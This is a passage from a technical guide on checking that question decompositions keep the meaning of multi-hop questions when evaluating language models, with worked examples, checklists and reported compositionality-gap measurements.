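Only the first line can go to the model as written, because the others contain variables. The second becomes a usable question once the bridge entity "Kevin Drew" replaces {performer}, and the third once the bridge entity "Toronto" replaces {city}.

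The question about Kwok Kin Pong and Edison Chen is parallel, meaning that its factual steps don't depend on each other:

1. date_1 (date): When was Kwok Kin Pong born? Answer: 30 March 1987.
2. date_2 (date): When was Edison Chen born? Answer: 7 October 1980.
3. first (text): Whose date is earlier, {date_1} or {date_2}? Answer: Edison Chen's.

The first two lines can go to the model in either order, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. The third requires no knowledge of either man. Yet when Wei, Lawrie and colleagues had a small model work through these steps with the relevant passages in front of it, the model found both dates and then gave the wrong answer, "Kwok". They examined 50 errors from this kind of stepwise answering on HotpotQA. In 18% of them, the model went wrong only at the last step, and in 40% it carried forward an earlier mistake. Most of the remaining 42% were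 due to the reference answers, which might list "Kevin Elliot Pollak" but not "Kevin Pollak".

An evaluator who is interested in knowledge can avoid many last-step errors by leaving comparisons and arithmetic to ordinary software.

### Questions that need dozens of answers

Wolfson and colleagues built MoNaCo this way. They expanded QDMR to 31 operations. Their software carries out every step that only filters, counts or compares earlier answers, while people answered the factual steps. To get natural questions, they asked crowd workers to write questions that an imagined person, such as an amateur chef or a history professor, might want answered. Many older multi-hop questions were made by joining simple ones and can sound odd, such as "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?", which few people would wonder unless they already knew the answer.

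One MoNaCo question is about the three most common professions among the fathers of women who won the Oscar for best actress. It has five steps, which might run:

1. List the winners.
2. Find the father of each winner.
3. Find the profession of each father.
4. Count the fathers in each profession.
5. Take the top three.

The second and third steps each turn into dozens of sub-questions, one for every winner or father. This is why questions in MoNaCo average 5.1 steps but 66.5 sub-questions (the median is 23).

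Steps that return lists are a weak point. When Wolfson and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of MoNaCo's list questions separately, it gave about 62% of the correct items on average, but only 2.5% when the correct list had more than 500 items. If the first step leaves out an actress, the later steps also leave out her father and his profession. So an evaluator should score the list for completeness, then use the correct list for the later steps. Recording the date also helps, because about half of MoNaCo's questions have answers that change every few years or more often.

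### Writing a decomposition with a model

People wrote the decompositions in BREAK and MoNaCo, but a language model can now produce a first draft. Six, Dufraisse and de Chalendar (2025) require in *DAGR* that the sub-questions be in logical order, that none be divisible into smaller questions, and that together they cover the whole of the original. They also expect each answer to be necessary for the next sub-question, which is true of nested questions but not of parallel ones.

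A procedure that meets these requirements goes roughly as follows:

1. Parse the question. Find what it asks for, which names it gives, which descriptions stand in for names, and which words (such as "not", "first" or "how many") call for an operation.
2. Find a part that can be asked on its own because it contains no unresolved description.
3. Write that part as one simple sub-question.
4. Put its answer in place of the description in the original question.
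5. Repeat until what remains is a single lookup or a calculation.

In the Greyhound example, the only sub-question that can be asked on its own at first is who performed *Darlings*. Replacing that description with "Kevin Drew" turns the original question into where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where Kevin Drew formed his band. The next sub-question is which city that was, and the last is where Greyhound buses leave from there.

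Models tend to put too much into each sub-question. The prompts in *MultiCube-RAG for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2026) therefore forbid descriptive clauses, and give "What is the capital of the state where person A was born?" as an example of what not to write. They also require the first sub-question to start with "when" if the original question asks who is younger.

It isn't always obvious when to stop splitting a question. Wolfson and colleagues stopped when each sub-question could be answered from a single Wikipedia page. A closed-book model answers without consulting any pages, so the evaluator has to judge what the model might have stored as one fact. "In which city did Kevin Drew form his band?" could take one lookup or two, because a model may first retrieve the band's name, Broken Social Scene, and then the city, Toronto. A sensible approach is to ask the larger question first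 and split it only if the model fails to answer it correctly.

Kang and Li argue against planning all the sub-questions in advance, because a planner that doesn't know the answers has to guess at the bridge entities. One system they describe was asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. It planned to look up the composer's label, with no step to identify the guitarist. Their own system writes one sub-question at a time and waits for the answer before writing the next. This suits a system that has to find the answer, but an evaluator usually has the reference answers already. An evaluator who plans ahead can check the decomposition before any model sees it and give every model the same sub-questions.

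Specialized models used to do poorly on unfamiliar types of question. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, trained copies of a small model on different collections and tested them on BREAK. The copy trained on BREAK matched the reference decomposition word for word 18% of the time. A copy trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions with two to four hops, never matched it. Some of this was a difference in style, because BREAK's workers had to use a restricted vocabulary. But the structure was worse too. On a measure of how much of the reference's steps and links would have to change to match the model's, where 0 means none, the copy trained on BREAK scored 0.21 and the copy trained on MuSiQue scored 0.59.

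General-purpose models don't need this training, even though their decompositions rarely match the reference ones word for word. GPT-4o, given a few examples, matched BREAK's reference less than 2% of the time. But when Han and Gardent had a small Llama model answer the sub-questions from the relevant passages, its F1 score was 65.8% with GPT-4o's decompositions and 62.9% with the specialist model's. They also trained the small Llama model to write decompositions. Four small models produced the training examples by each proposing a decomposition and then voting on the best, which required only five examples written by people. With the trained Llama model's decompositions, the F1 score was 66.7%.

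Human reviews suggest that more recent models break questions down fairly reliably. Madhwal and colleagues judged 103 of 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B valid. In *FineVerify* (2026), reviewers checked 30 questions per model and found that GPT-5-mini had preserved the requirements of all 30 and Gemini-3-flash those of 29. These samples are small, and the task was to turn a question into a list of requirements to verify, which is easier than getting a long chain of sub-questions right. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) reports that 250 of 258 sub-questions written by GPT-4.1-mini for database queries were valid, but warns that valid sub-questions can still be incomplete or in the wrong order. Checking sub-questions one by one is therefore not enough to show that a decomposition keeps the meaning of the original question.

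### Direct, assistive and incremental answering

With a decomposition ready, an evaluator can question the model in the three ways that Madhwal and colleagues compare:

| Way of answering | Calls to the model | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One | The complex question |
| Assistive | One | The complex question, all the sub-questions with their placeholders, and its own answers as it writes them |
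| Incremental | One for each sub-question | The current sub-question, with earlier answers filled in |

Assistive answering gives the model all the sub-questions but not the bridge entities. For the Greyhound question, the sub-questions show that the model needs to find a performer, then a city, then a bus station, but it has to supply the names. It can also use later sub-questions to interpret earlier ones. If it has learned about several works called *Darlings*, the mention of a band in the second sub-question suggests that it should pick the album.

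In incremental answering, the model gets "In which city did Kevin Drew form his band?" with no indication that the original question involves buses. Madhwal and colleagues fill in names like Kevin Drew's from the model's own earlier answers. Their final prompt gives the model all the sub-questions and answers and tells it to use them to answer the original question. An evaluator who needs only the sub-answers, or who combines them with software, can omit this prompt.

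A model asked for a direct answer may still work through several steps. Madhwal and colleagues describe direct answering as leaving the decomposition to the model. They ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, so it could break the question into parts while thinking, even though their prompt told it to give only a short final answer. For a model like this, comparing direct and incremental answering largely means comparing the model's own decomposition with the evaluator's. To find out what the model can do without writing out steps, an evaluator has to switch thinking off, if the developer allows it.

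### Logical parts and background prerequisites

Sub-questions are logical parts of a question if their correct answers, together with the rule for combining them, determine its answer. Background prerequisites are sub-questions whose answers help but don't settle the question. For example, "When was Kwok Kin Pong born?" and "When was Edison Chen born?" are logical parts of "Who was born first, Kwok Kin Pong or Edison Chen?", because comparing the two dates gives the answer.

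The logical parts of a question don't have to appear in its wording. *Learning to Decompose* (Zhou, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) discusses the question "Is Albany, GA more crowded than Albany, NY?" If "crowded" means people per square mile, the population and area of each city are enough to answer it, though the question mentions neither. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) separates questions that need such implicit reasoning from those that follow a chain of entities or compare two things.

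Zhou and colleagues tested how much the parts contribute by giving a model with 3 billion parameters yes-or-no questions of this kind, such as whether the Swiss Guard could fill the chairs of the Virginia General Assembly. The answer is no, because the Guard has 135 men and the Assembly has 140 seats. The model was right 53.3% of the time with the question alone, 59.7% when it also had the sub-questions, and 84.5% when it had the facts that answered them as well. The sub-questions were therefore of little use to this model without those facts, though a modern model would know many more of them.

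Sub-questions that seem too obvious to ask are easy to leave out. When asked whether Cyril Ramaphosa could become Secretary General of NATO, Zhou and colleagues' system found that he is the president of South Africa and that South Africa is not a member of NATO, and it answered no. That answer follows only if the Secretary General must come from a member country, which neither fact establishes. A third sub-question about who is eligible would supply the missing premise.

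*STaD* (2026) describes a way to look for such gaps. A model receives the intermediate steps and their answers, but not the original question, and must produce the final answer. It succeeded on about 99% of the problems in two datasets and 87.5% of those in a third, a set of school word problems. A person can run a similar check by asking whether the answer to the whole question could still be in doubt if all the sub-answers were right.

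Most "why" and "should" questions can be broken only into prerequisites, which are sub-questions whose answers are relevant to the original question but don't settle it. An evaluator might break "Why did Oasis break up?" into when Noel Gallagher left, what happened backstage in Paris, and how he and his brother got on before then. Two biographers could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the row in Paris caused the split or only brought it forward. Likewise, the number of people who speak French and the time it takes to learn Spanish are relevant to which language a user should study, but the choice also depends on what the user wants from it. Forecasts and questions about who or what is best usually have only prerequisites too.

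Even a request for advice can sometimes be broken into sub-questions. In one MoNaCo question, someone wants to cook a traditional Bulgarian meal for a girlfriend who is allergic to eggs and dairy. The allergy gives a rule for choosing dishes, so the question can be broken into listing traditional Bulgarian dishes, finding their ingredients, and removing the dishes that contain eggs or dairy.

When a question has only prerequisites, an evaluator can still use them to test a model's background knowledge. But if the model answers them all correctly and then gives a strange account of why Oasis broke up, those answers don't show that the account is wrong, and the evaluator can't count it as a failure to combine known facts.

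## How to check that the sub-questions keep the meaning of the question

If the sub-questions together have the same meaning as the original question, a model that answers all of them correctly but gets the original wrong seems to have failed to combine what it knew. If their combined meaning is slightly different, the evaluator may have marked a correct answer to the original question as wrong.

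### What keeping the meaning requires

A decomposition preserves the meaning of a question if, whenever someone answers all the sub-questions correctly, the combining rule gives the correct answer to the original question and that answer is of the type the question asked for. Madhwal and colleagues set much the same standard for their own decompositions.

"Whenever" also covers cases where the facts are different from the actual ones. For example, one half of the future-wife question is "What was the maiden name of the second assassinated US president's mother?" An evaluator might begin with "Who was the second US president to die of a gunshot wound?" The answer is James Garfield, so the decomposition gives the correct final answer, "Ballou", but only by luck. If John Wilkes Booth had killed Lincoln with a knife, the second president to die of a gunshot wound would have been William McKinley,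 and the decomposition would have returned the wrong mother. The sub-question also tests the wrong knowledge, because a model can know which presidents were assassinated without knowing how each was killed.

The definition needs two additions. First, every sub-question must have an answer whenever the original question does. Otherwise, a decomposition could meet the definition only because nobody can answer all its sub-questions correctly. For example, "Who was the wife of the fifteenth president?" has no correct answer, since Buchanan never married. Second, if a sub-question has several correct answers, such as the two founders of View Askew Productions, the final answer must be correct whichever of them the model gives. Asking for a list is usually the simplest way to ensure this.

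### Properties that are easy to confuse with it

Many fact-checking systems break a chatbot's response into small claims and check each one against evidence, so fact-checkers have had to define several related properties of these claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage, atomicity, decontextualization and entailment. Coverage means that the claims together capture everything checkable in the original sentence. Atomicity concerns how much information each claim contains. Decontextualization means that each claim makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. Entailment means that each claim follows from the original, with nothing added.

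Most of this also applies to questions. An evaluator also has to watch for leakage, which matters less to a fact-checker. The table shows five ways to break up the question about the president's mother. Each gets something right and something wrong.

| Sub-questions | What is right | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the second US president to die by assassination, and who was his mother? What was {mother}'s maiden name? | They preserve the meaning | The opening sub-question is not atomic, so a wrong answer doesn't show which fact is missing |
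| Which US presidents died by assassination? What was the maiden name of {president}'s mother? | Both are simple and clear | Nothing covers "second", so they return four names |
| Who was the second US president? Which US presidents died by assassination? What was the maiden name of {president}'s mother? | They cover both "second" and "assassinated" | They lose the link between the two words, and may lead to the mother of John Adams |
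| Who was the second US president to die by assassination? What was his mother's maiden name? | They preserve the meaning if the model sees them together | "His" means nothing in a separate call |
| Who was the second US president to die by assassination? What was the maiden name of James Garfield's mother? | They preserve the meaning and make sense alone | A model that sees both at once can copy Garfield's name |

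Sub-questions can also cover every part of a question but lose the links between the parts. This caused the only faulty decomposition that reviewers found among 60 in *FineVerify*. The question mentioned an author "who was nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s". Gemini-3-flash split this into one nomination for a writing award and another for "a second writing award". Every word of the original has a counterpart, but an author nominated once for each of two different awards would now pass. The reviewers corrected this by leaving the condition whole.

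Atomicity has no single correct level. Magomere and colleagues compared their system, which produced 8.14 claims on average, with two earlier systems, which produced 1.66 and 22.92. Both earlier systems scored about six points lower at fact-checking. The systems differed in other ways, so the number of claims may not explain the whole gap. But splitting as finely as possible is not a safe rule, and the example of the two nominations suggests why.

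Sub-questions that don't make sense on their own can make a system's answers much less accurate. In *Hi-Q*, Kim, Park and Han (2026) describe a system that answers multi-hop questions from a collection of passages. When they removed the part that made the system wait for one answer before asking the sub-question that depended on it, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 57.9% to 47.1%.

### A worked example: the northernmost capital

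Madhwal and colleagues give an example program for the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The program lists the founding members, finds their capitals and picks the northernmost. Even this simple program has at least three problems.

One problem is that the last step returns a city, but the question asks for a member state. The declared types don't catch this because "Berlin" and "Germany" are both text. An evaluator can fix it by having software keep each capital paired with its country and return the country. Adding a fourth step instead would give the model another question to get wrong.

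The last step also requires more knowledge than it seems to. To choose between Berlin and Amsterdam, a model has to know that Berlin is further north, and the difference is only about 0.15 degrees of latitude. If the model picks Amsterdam, an evaluator might record a failure to combine facts when the model was missing a fact. The evaluator could tell these two failures apart by asking for the latitude of each capital and comparing the answers with software.

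The biggest problem is the phrase "founding member". It usually refers to the six countries that set up the European Communities in the 1950s: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. But the European Union itself began in November 1993, when the Maastricht Treaty took effect, and its twelve original members included Denmark. Capitals can also change. West Germany's was Bonn, which is well south of Amsterdam.

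| Founding members | Capitals | Northernmost capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six of the 1950s | Today's | Berlin | Germany |
| The six of the 1950s | Those of 1957 | Amsterdam | The Netherlands |
| The twelve of 1993 | Today's or those of 1993 | Copenhagen | Denmark |

The word "has" counts against using the capitals of 1957. Germany and Denmark are both reasonable answers.

Madhwal and colleagues tried to prevent such problems by checking every decomposition by hand, removing ambiguous questions, and excluding questions with words such as "currently" or "now", because their answers might change. The example may only illustrate the format, but it shows how a question can pass such filters. Its answer depends on a date even though it contains no word like "currently", and "founding member" doesn't look ambiguous to a reader who has only the six in mind.

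The program leaves the meaning of "founding member" open, because its first sub-question uses the same phrase. The evaluator settles the meaning later, perhaps without noticing, by writing down six countries as the correct answer. Each sub-question then has a correct answer, and together they lead to Germany. Suppose that a model answers the whole question with "Denmark" but lists the six countries when asked for the founding members. It may have read the phrase in two different ways and made no factual mistake, but it will seem to have known the parts and failed to combine them.

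### Running the decomposition with known answers

An evaluator who has the correct answers to all the sub-questions can fill them in, apply the combining rule and compare the result with the reference answer. For the European Union program, this gives "Berlin" where the reference answer should be a country, so the evaluator can see that the result is the wrong type. The check also finds placeholders that refer to the wrong step, reversed comparisons, and missing conditions that change the answer.

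This check doesn't detect a decomposition that is right by luck, such as the one about gunshot wounds. The evaluator can catch some of these by changing a fact and running the decomposition again, for example by supposing that Lincoln had been stabbed to death and seeing whether the steps still lead to the second assassinated president. The check also doesn't reveal an ambiguity if the evaluator used the same reading to write both the reference answer and the answers to the sub-questions.

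When the result disagrees with the reference answer, the fault may lie in the question or the reference answer rather than in the decomposition. *FineVerify* describes a system that splits a question into conditions and checks proposed answers against each of them. Its developers ran it on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, inspected the cases that looked suspicious, and found ten faulty items. One question described the author of an article as the winner of an architecture medal, but the author and the winner were two people with the same name. Another asked for an esports player's previous team, but the reference answer included only one of three correct answers. There may be more faulty items among the cases they didn't inspect.

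### Rebuilding the question from its parts

A round-trip check can be done without answering the sub-questions. Someone combines them into a single question and compares it with the original. The European Union program becomes "Which is the northernmost city among the capitals of the founding members of the European Union?" The answer to this question would be a city, so the comparison shows that the program gives the wrong type of answer. It can't reveal that "founding members" is ambiguous, because the phrase appears in both versions.

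Kim and colleagues' system splits a question in two only if the passages it has found don't answer it. In a further call, the language model checks whether the two parts, "when recomposed, are equivalent to the original question", and rewrites them if they aren't. Across three benchmarks, the model rewrote between 14.8% and 18.8% of the splits.

That isn't an error rate, since the model could have rewritten some sound splits and approved some bad ones. The check had little effect on the final answers. On MuSiQue, a set of two- to four-hop questions, the F1 score was 57.2 with the check and 56.5 without it. On the four-hop questions, the scores were 39.2 and 38.2. Kim and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in splitting rarely affect the final answer, because a sub-question that the passages can't answer leads to another split or a repair. An evaluator has no later step that corrects a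 faulty sub-question, so the model's answer to it becomes part of the record of what the model knows.

Their check may also be too easy to pass. The model is given the original question along with the sub-questions, so it can read a missing condition into them. A stricter check would be to have a second model, or a person, reconstruct the question from the sub-questions without seeing the original, and then compare the two.

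### Checking each condition

Another approach is to list the conditions in the original question and look for the sub-question that deals with each one. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) applies this kind of check to questions that two models wrote from claims in WiCE, a dataset based on Wikipedia. WiCE already divides each claim into smaller ones, and a third model judged whether the questions addressed them. The questions written by OpenAI's o4-mini covered 89.16% of the smaller claims, and those by QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, covered 87.41%.

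Coverage of 89% may be good enough for claims, but it could be a problem for a question with many conditions, because a single omission can change the answer. If each of five conditions had an independent 89% chance of appearing in the sub-questions, all five would appear only 56% of the time. Omissions probably cluster in difficult cases, so the real figure would be higher, but an average coverage score is still weak evidence that any particular decomposition is complete. The figures also depend on the judge, which saw the evidence for each claim as well as the questions and may have overestimated coverage.

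Sub-questions can cover every part of a question and still change its meaning, as the third row of the table about the president's mother shows. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent such errors by having their model name the relations within a sentence, including cause, time, comparison, negation and membership, before splitting it. A similar list would have helped with the example of the author's two nominations, where the relation was a count.

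The sub-questions should also be checked for conditions that the original question doesn't contain. For example, a sub-question might ask for the founding members' capitals "in Western Europe" when the original sets no such limit. Checking only that the sub-questions keep every condition of the original won't reveal the addition.

### Human reviewers and reference decompositions

People can apply all these checks at once and notice problems that nobody thought to list. The experts' review of BREAK suggests that serious errors are uncommon in carefully written decompositions. But a reviewer who knows what the original question means tends to read that meaning into the sub-questions, even when their wording doesn't express it. Madhwal and colleagues checked their decompositions by hand and still published one that returns a city instead of a country.

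It helps to have two reviewers work separately, as *FineVerify* did before calling a benchmark item faulty. It helps more if they do different jobs. One can answer the sub-questions without seeing the original question, while the other looks for every way to read the original and answers each one. In the European Union example, only the second reviewer is likely to find Denmark.

An evaluator can also compare a new decomposition with one that people wrote earlier. BREAK's scoring methods count exact matches or measure how many words or steps must change to turn one decomposition into the other. These scores take little computation, but they measure resemblance, and a good decomposition may differ from the human-written one. In Han and Gardent's tests, GPT-4o's decompositions rarely resembled the human-written ones, yet they were more useful than a specialist model's.

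A decomposition can also closely resemble the reference and still contain a serious error. For example, replacing "whose date of birth is earlier" with "whose date of birth is later" leaves nearly all the words and steps the same but reverses the answer. Low scores can therefore help identify decompositions to check, but a high score doesn't show that a decomposition keeps the question's meaning.

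### When merging undoes a good decomposition

Even a sound decomposition that the evaluator has checked can lose the original question's meaning if a model rewrites the sub-questions as the answers come in. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a question, answers the sub-questions that don't depend on others, and then writes a simpler question that treats those answers as known facts. The new question should have the same answer as the old one.

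One example question is whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, the groups of species ranked just below families. The reference answer is no, because "cypress" is a common name for trees in several genera. The system correctly split this into a question about each plant, but then merged them into "Cypress is a genus, Is Ajuga a genus?" and answered yes.

The merged question is only about Ajuga. Even if the model had correctly said that Cypress is not a genus, a merged question of this form would still have produced a "yes", which is the wrong answer to the original question. In the example Teng and colleagues print, the mistake behind the wrong final answer came before the merge, when the model said that Cypress is a genus. Merging made that mistake harder to find, because it turned the wrong answer into a premise that no later step would check.

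In their other example, the question is who was the executive producer of the film with a score by Jerry Goldsmith. The system listed four such films and found executive producers for three of them. Merging then reduced the sub-question about the producers to "Who is the executive producer?", which doesn't mention any film. The model answered "Steven Spielberg", but the reference answer is Ronald Shusett, the executive producer of *Alien*.

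Teng and colleagues present this as a case where merging broke the link between the sub-questions. It did, but the original question was also faulty, because Goldsmith wrote the music for well over a hundred films. Spielberg was an executive producer of one of them, *Innerspace*, so he fits the question as written. The longer list the system had before merging was arguably the best answer, but it also scored zero.

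They acknowledge that their system can't detect or repair a poor decomposition, and that it often misjudges which sub-questions depend on each other. In one test, they still split the questions but removed the record of these dependencies. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems was 82.7%, compared with 82.9% without splitting and 83.6% with the full system. They conclude that poor guidance can be worse than none, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence for this.

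An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the wording in advance and having software insert answers only at placeholders. Someone should still read a few of the finished sub-questions, because an inserted answer can also cause problems. For example, if the European Union program inserted the whole list at once, it would produce "What is the capital city of Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany?"

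### Should a decomposition keep the user's mistake?

The Goldsmith question presupposes that there was only one film. To find a presupposition like this, an evaluator can imagine several possible answers and look for what they all imply. For example, any year given in answer to "In what year did James Buchanan marry?" implies that he married.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro found that models add presuppositions of their own when they break up a claim. Given the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928, a model might ask "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" This assumes both that there were Oscars that year and that a Bollywood film won one. Their remedy is to have a model rewrite each question as a short series:

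1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
2. If there was, has any Bollywood movie won it?
3. If so, which one?

They note that the Oscars were first awarded in 1929, so the series should stop at the opening question. But the ceremony in May 1929 honored films from 1927 and 1928, so a model that says there was an Oscar "for 1928" isn't clearly wrong.

Their method made fact-checking more accurate than asking a model to judge the whole claim, but most of the gain came from using questions, not from removing presuppositions from them. In the nine comparisons in their main table, removing presuppositions changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points compared with ordinary decomposition. Accuracy rose in six, stayed the same in one and fell in two. They also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. The case for exposing presuppositions therefore rests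 more on logic than on these results.

When the user's question contains a mistake, correcting it in the sub-questions is worse than keeping it. Replacing a mistaken "1928" with "1929", for example, gives the model a question that the user didn't ask and hides the fact that the user was wrong. Keeping the mistake preserves the question's meaning, but a sub-question with a false presupposition has no correct answer, so an evaluator can grade the model on it only by giving credit for rejecting the premise.

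The best solution is to expose the mistake without correcting it. The decomposition can start with "Did James Buchanan ever marry?" and continue to the year of the marriage only if the answer is yes. Its combining rule needs an extra outcome, that the question has no direct answer because he never married. This meets the definition of meaning preservation, since the correct response to the original question is also that he never married.

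The extra sub-question, whether Buchanan ever married, hints to the model that he may not have. To test whether the model would notice the mistake unprompted, the evaluator has to ask the original question first, in a separate conversation.

### Vague words

A vague word causes a different problem, because it gives the question too many possible answers. "Crowded", in the question about the two Albanys, might mean people per square mile or people per room. The View Askew question is about who produced "numerous" films with Jason Lee, but it is unclear how many films count as numerous.

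One option is to discard the question, as Madhwal and colleagues did with ambiguous ones. This keeps ambiguity out of the measurements, but the results then apply only to carefully worded questions, and many of the questions users ask are not carefully worded.

The evaluator can also rewrite the original question so that it has only one answer, such as "Which of the twelve countries that formed the European Union in 1993 has the northernmost capital today?" The evaluator must then also use this version when asking the model the whole question directly. If the model gets the vague version directly but sub-questions based on the precise one, a difference between its answers may come only from the wording.

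The evaluator can also keep the vague question and write a decomposition for each reasonable reading. A model that answers "Denmark" then gets credit if that is the right answer under the twelve-member reading, and its answers to the matching sub-questions show whether it knew the underlying facts. This option takes the most work of the three, but only it can show how a model interprets the questions people really ask.

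### A checklist

An evaluator can go through these steps before putting any sub-question to a model:

1. Write down what type of answer the question asks for (a country, a date, a list) and make sure that the last step returns it.
2. Look for words with more than one reasonable reading. Choose a reading, or write a decomposition for each, and use the same reading in the original question and the reference answers.
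3. Record the date on which the answers are correct, even if the question contains no word like "currently".
4. List every condition in the question, including small words such as "not", "only", "first" and "twice". Find the step that deals with each, and check that the links between conditions survive.
5. Read the sub-questions for anything that the original doesn't contain.
6. Work out what each sub-question takes for granted. If that could be false, ask about it first and allow for the outcome that the question has no direct answer.
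7. Fill in the correct answers and run the decomposition. If a sub-question has several correct answers, try them all.
8. Change one of the facts and run it again, to see whether it was right by luck.
9. Give the sub-questions to someone who hasn't seen the original, ask them to write the question they think it was, and compare the two.
10. Read each sub-question exactly as the model will see it, with the names filled in. It should make sense without the others if the model gets it in a separate call.
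11. Look for facts hidden in a step that seems to need only reasoning, such as the latitudes of Berlin and Amsterdam.
12. Check whether any sub-question gives away a name or fact that the original left the model to find. If one does, keep it out of any conversation in which the model still has to find that name or fact.

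## Knowing the parts but failing the whole question

An evaluator has checked the decomposition of the future-wife question, and a model answers all four sub-questions correctly. In a separate conversation, the model gets the original question wrong, answering "Eliza Ballou". It may have had all the facts it needed and failed to combine them, but the evaluator has to rule out other explanations before concluding this.

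### What the inference assumes

To say that a model knows all the parts of a question, and that the whole is therefore within its reach, an evaluator has to assume five things:

1. The decomposition keeps the meaning of the original question.
2. The model knows each part reliably. A single right answer may be a guess, or a fact that the model recalls only some of the time.
3. The model can recall each part in the setting of the whole question, which doesn't name the bridge entities.
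4. The model can carry out the combining rule, such as comparing two dates or joining a first name to a surname.
5. The model makes a proper attempt, and the grader recognizes a right answer.

A wrong answer to the whole question means at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't show which. For example, if the model only guessed "Jane" when asked about Harriet Lane's mother, its failure on the whole question reflects a gap in its knowledge.

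The phrase "within its reach" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model can answer if it writes out its steps, or that it can answer immediately. Many models can do the first but not the second, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which was tested.

### The compositionality gap in numbers

Imagine a set of 100 two-part questions. A model answers each whole question and, in separate calls, both of its sub-questions. The results fall into four cells:

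| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts known | 50 | 34 | 84 |
| At least one part not known | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model knew both parts of 84 questions but got 34 of those questions wrong. Its compositionality gap is therefore 34/84, or about 40%. The calculation excludes the 10 questions that the model got right without knowing both parts, which raise a separate problem about what right answers prove.

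The same 34 failures are also 34% of all the questions, which is how often a user would run into this kind of failure, and 85% of the model's 40 wrong answers. Papers don't always make clear which percentage they report. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap in a sentence that could refer to a share of all questions, but in its results the gap is a share of the questions whose parts the model knew.

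The 40% is also imprecise because it is based on only 84 questions. If they are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 51%.

The gap can grow when a model improves. If the model learned the missing facts for the six questions in the bottom right cell but still got those questions wrong, it would know both parts of 90 questions and fail 40 of them. Its gap would rise from 40% to 44%, even though it knew more and gave no new wrong answers. A comparison of two models should therefore include all four cells, or at least the number of questions for which each model knew both parts.

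### Why the evaluator has to count question by question

Suppose a report on the same model gives only three totals: it knew the first part of 92% of the questions, knew the second part of 90%, and answered 60% of the whole questions correctly. These totals don't determine how often it knew both parts.

If the questions with an unknown first part (8%) and those with an unknown second part (10%) never overlap, the model is missing something in 18% of cases and knows both parts in 82%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is missing something in only 10% and knows both parts in 90%. In general, for two parts known at rates a and b:

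max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share with both parts known ≤ min(a, b)

The range widens quickly with more parts. If each question has five parts and the model knows each part 90% of the time, it can know all five parts for anywhere from 50% to 90% of the questions.

The gap is even less certain than the joint figure, because the totals also don't show which whole questions the model got right. If it knew both parts of 82 questions, the three totals allow any gap from 27% to 49%. The gap is 27% if all 60 right answers were to those questions, which leaves 22 failures. It is 49% (40/82) if all 40 wrong answers were to those questions.

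Subtracting one average from another can therefore miscount the failures to combine known facts. The model answered every part correctly for 84% of the questions and answered 60% of the whole questions correctly, so subtracting would give 24 failures per 100 questions. The actual number is 34, because the model answered 10 of the whole questions correctly despite missing a part.

### Measurements from GPT-3 onward

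Press and colleagues first measured the gap in 2022 on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites their work as evidence that making models larger won't by itself close the gap.

Later measurements mostly agree. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* tested newer models on four tasks with 100 examples each. The models had to name the capital of the country a park is in, give the birth year of a book's author, translate the opposite of an English word into Spanish, and add 100 to a number and double the result.

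| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had a smaller gap, but the benefit of size diminished, and the gap didn't shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning helped o4-mini a lot but DeepSeek-R1 only modestly. Both were limited to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning.

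These figures may overstate the problem for ordinary questions. The prompts showed ten examples of inputs and outputs, such as book titles followed by years, and left the model to work out the rule. A model that took the years to be publication dates, when they were actually the authors' birth years, would fail the whole task while passing both parts. It would have misunderstood the task rather than failed to combine the facts. Gaps can be smaller when the question is in plain language. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of up to 18% on two-hop questions whose sub-questions the models had answered correctly.

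Success also depends on the type of bridge entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found that, on questions without shortcuts, the best models combined known facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year, as in a question about who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. About 96% of the 7,232 test cases use a year as the bridge entity, so the low overall success rates given earlier for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mostly describe such questions. The same models would have had much higher success rates on a test set built around countries. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, its rate rose from 7.6% to 92.8%.

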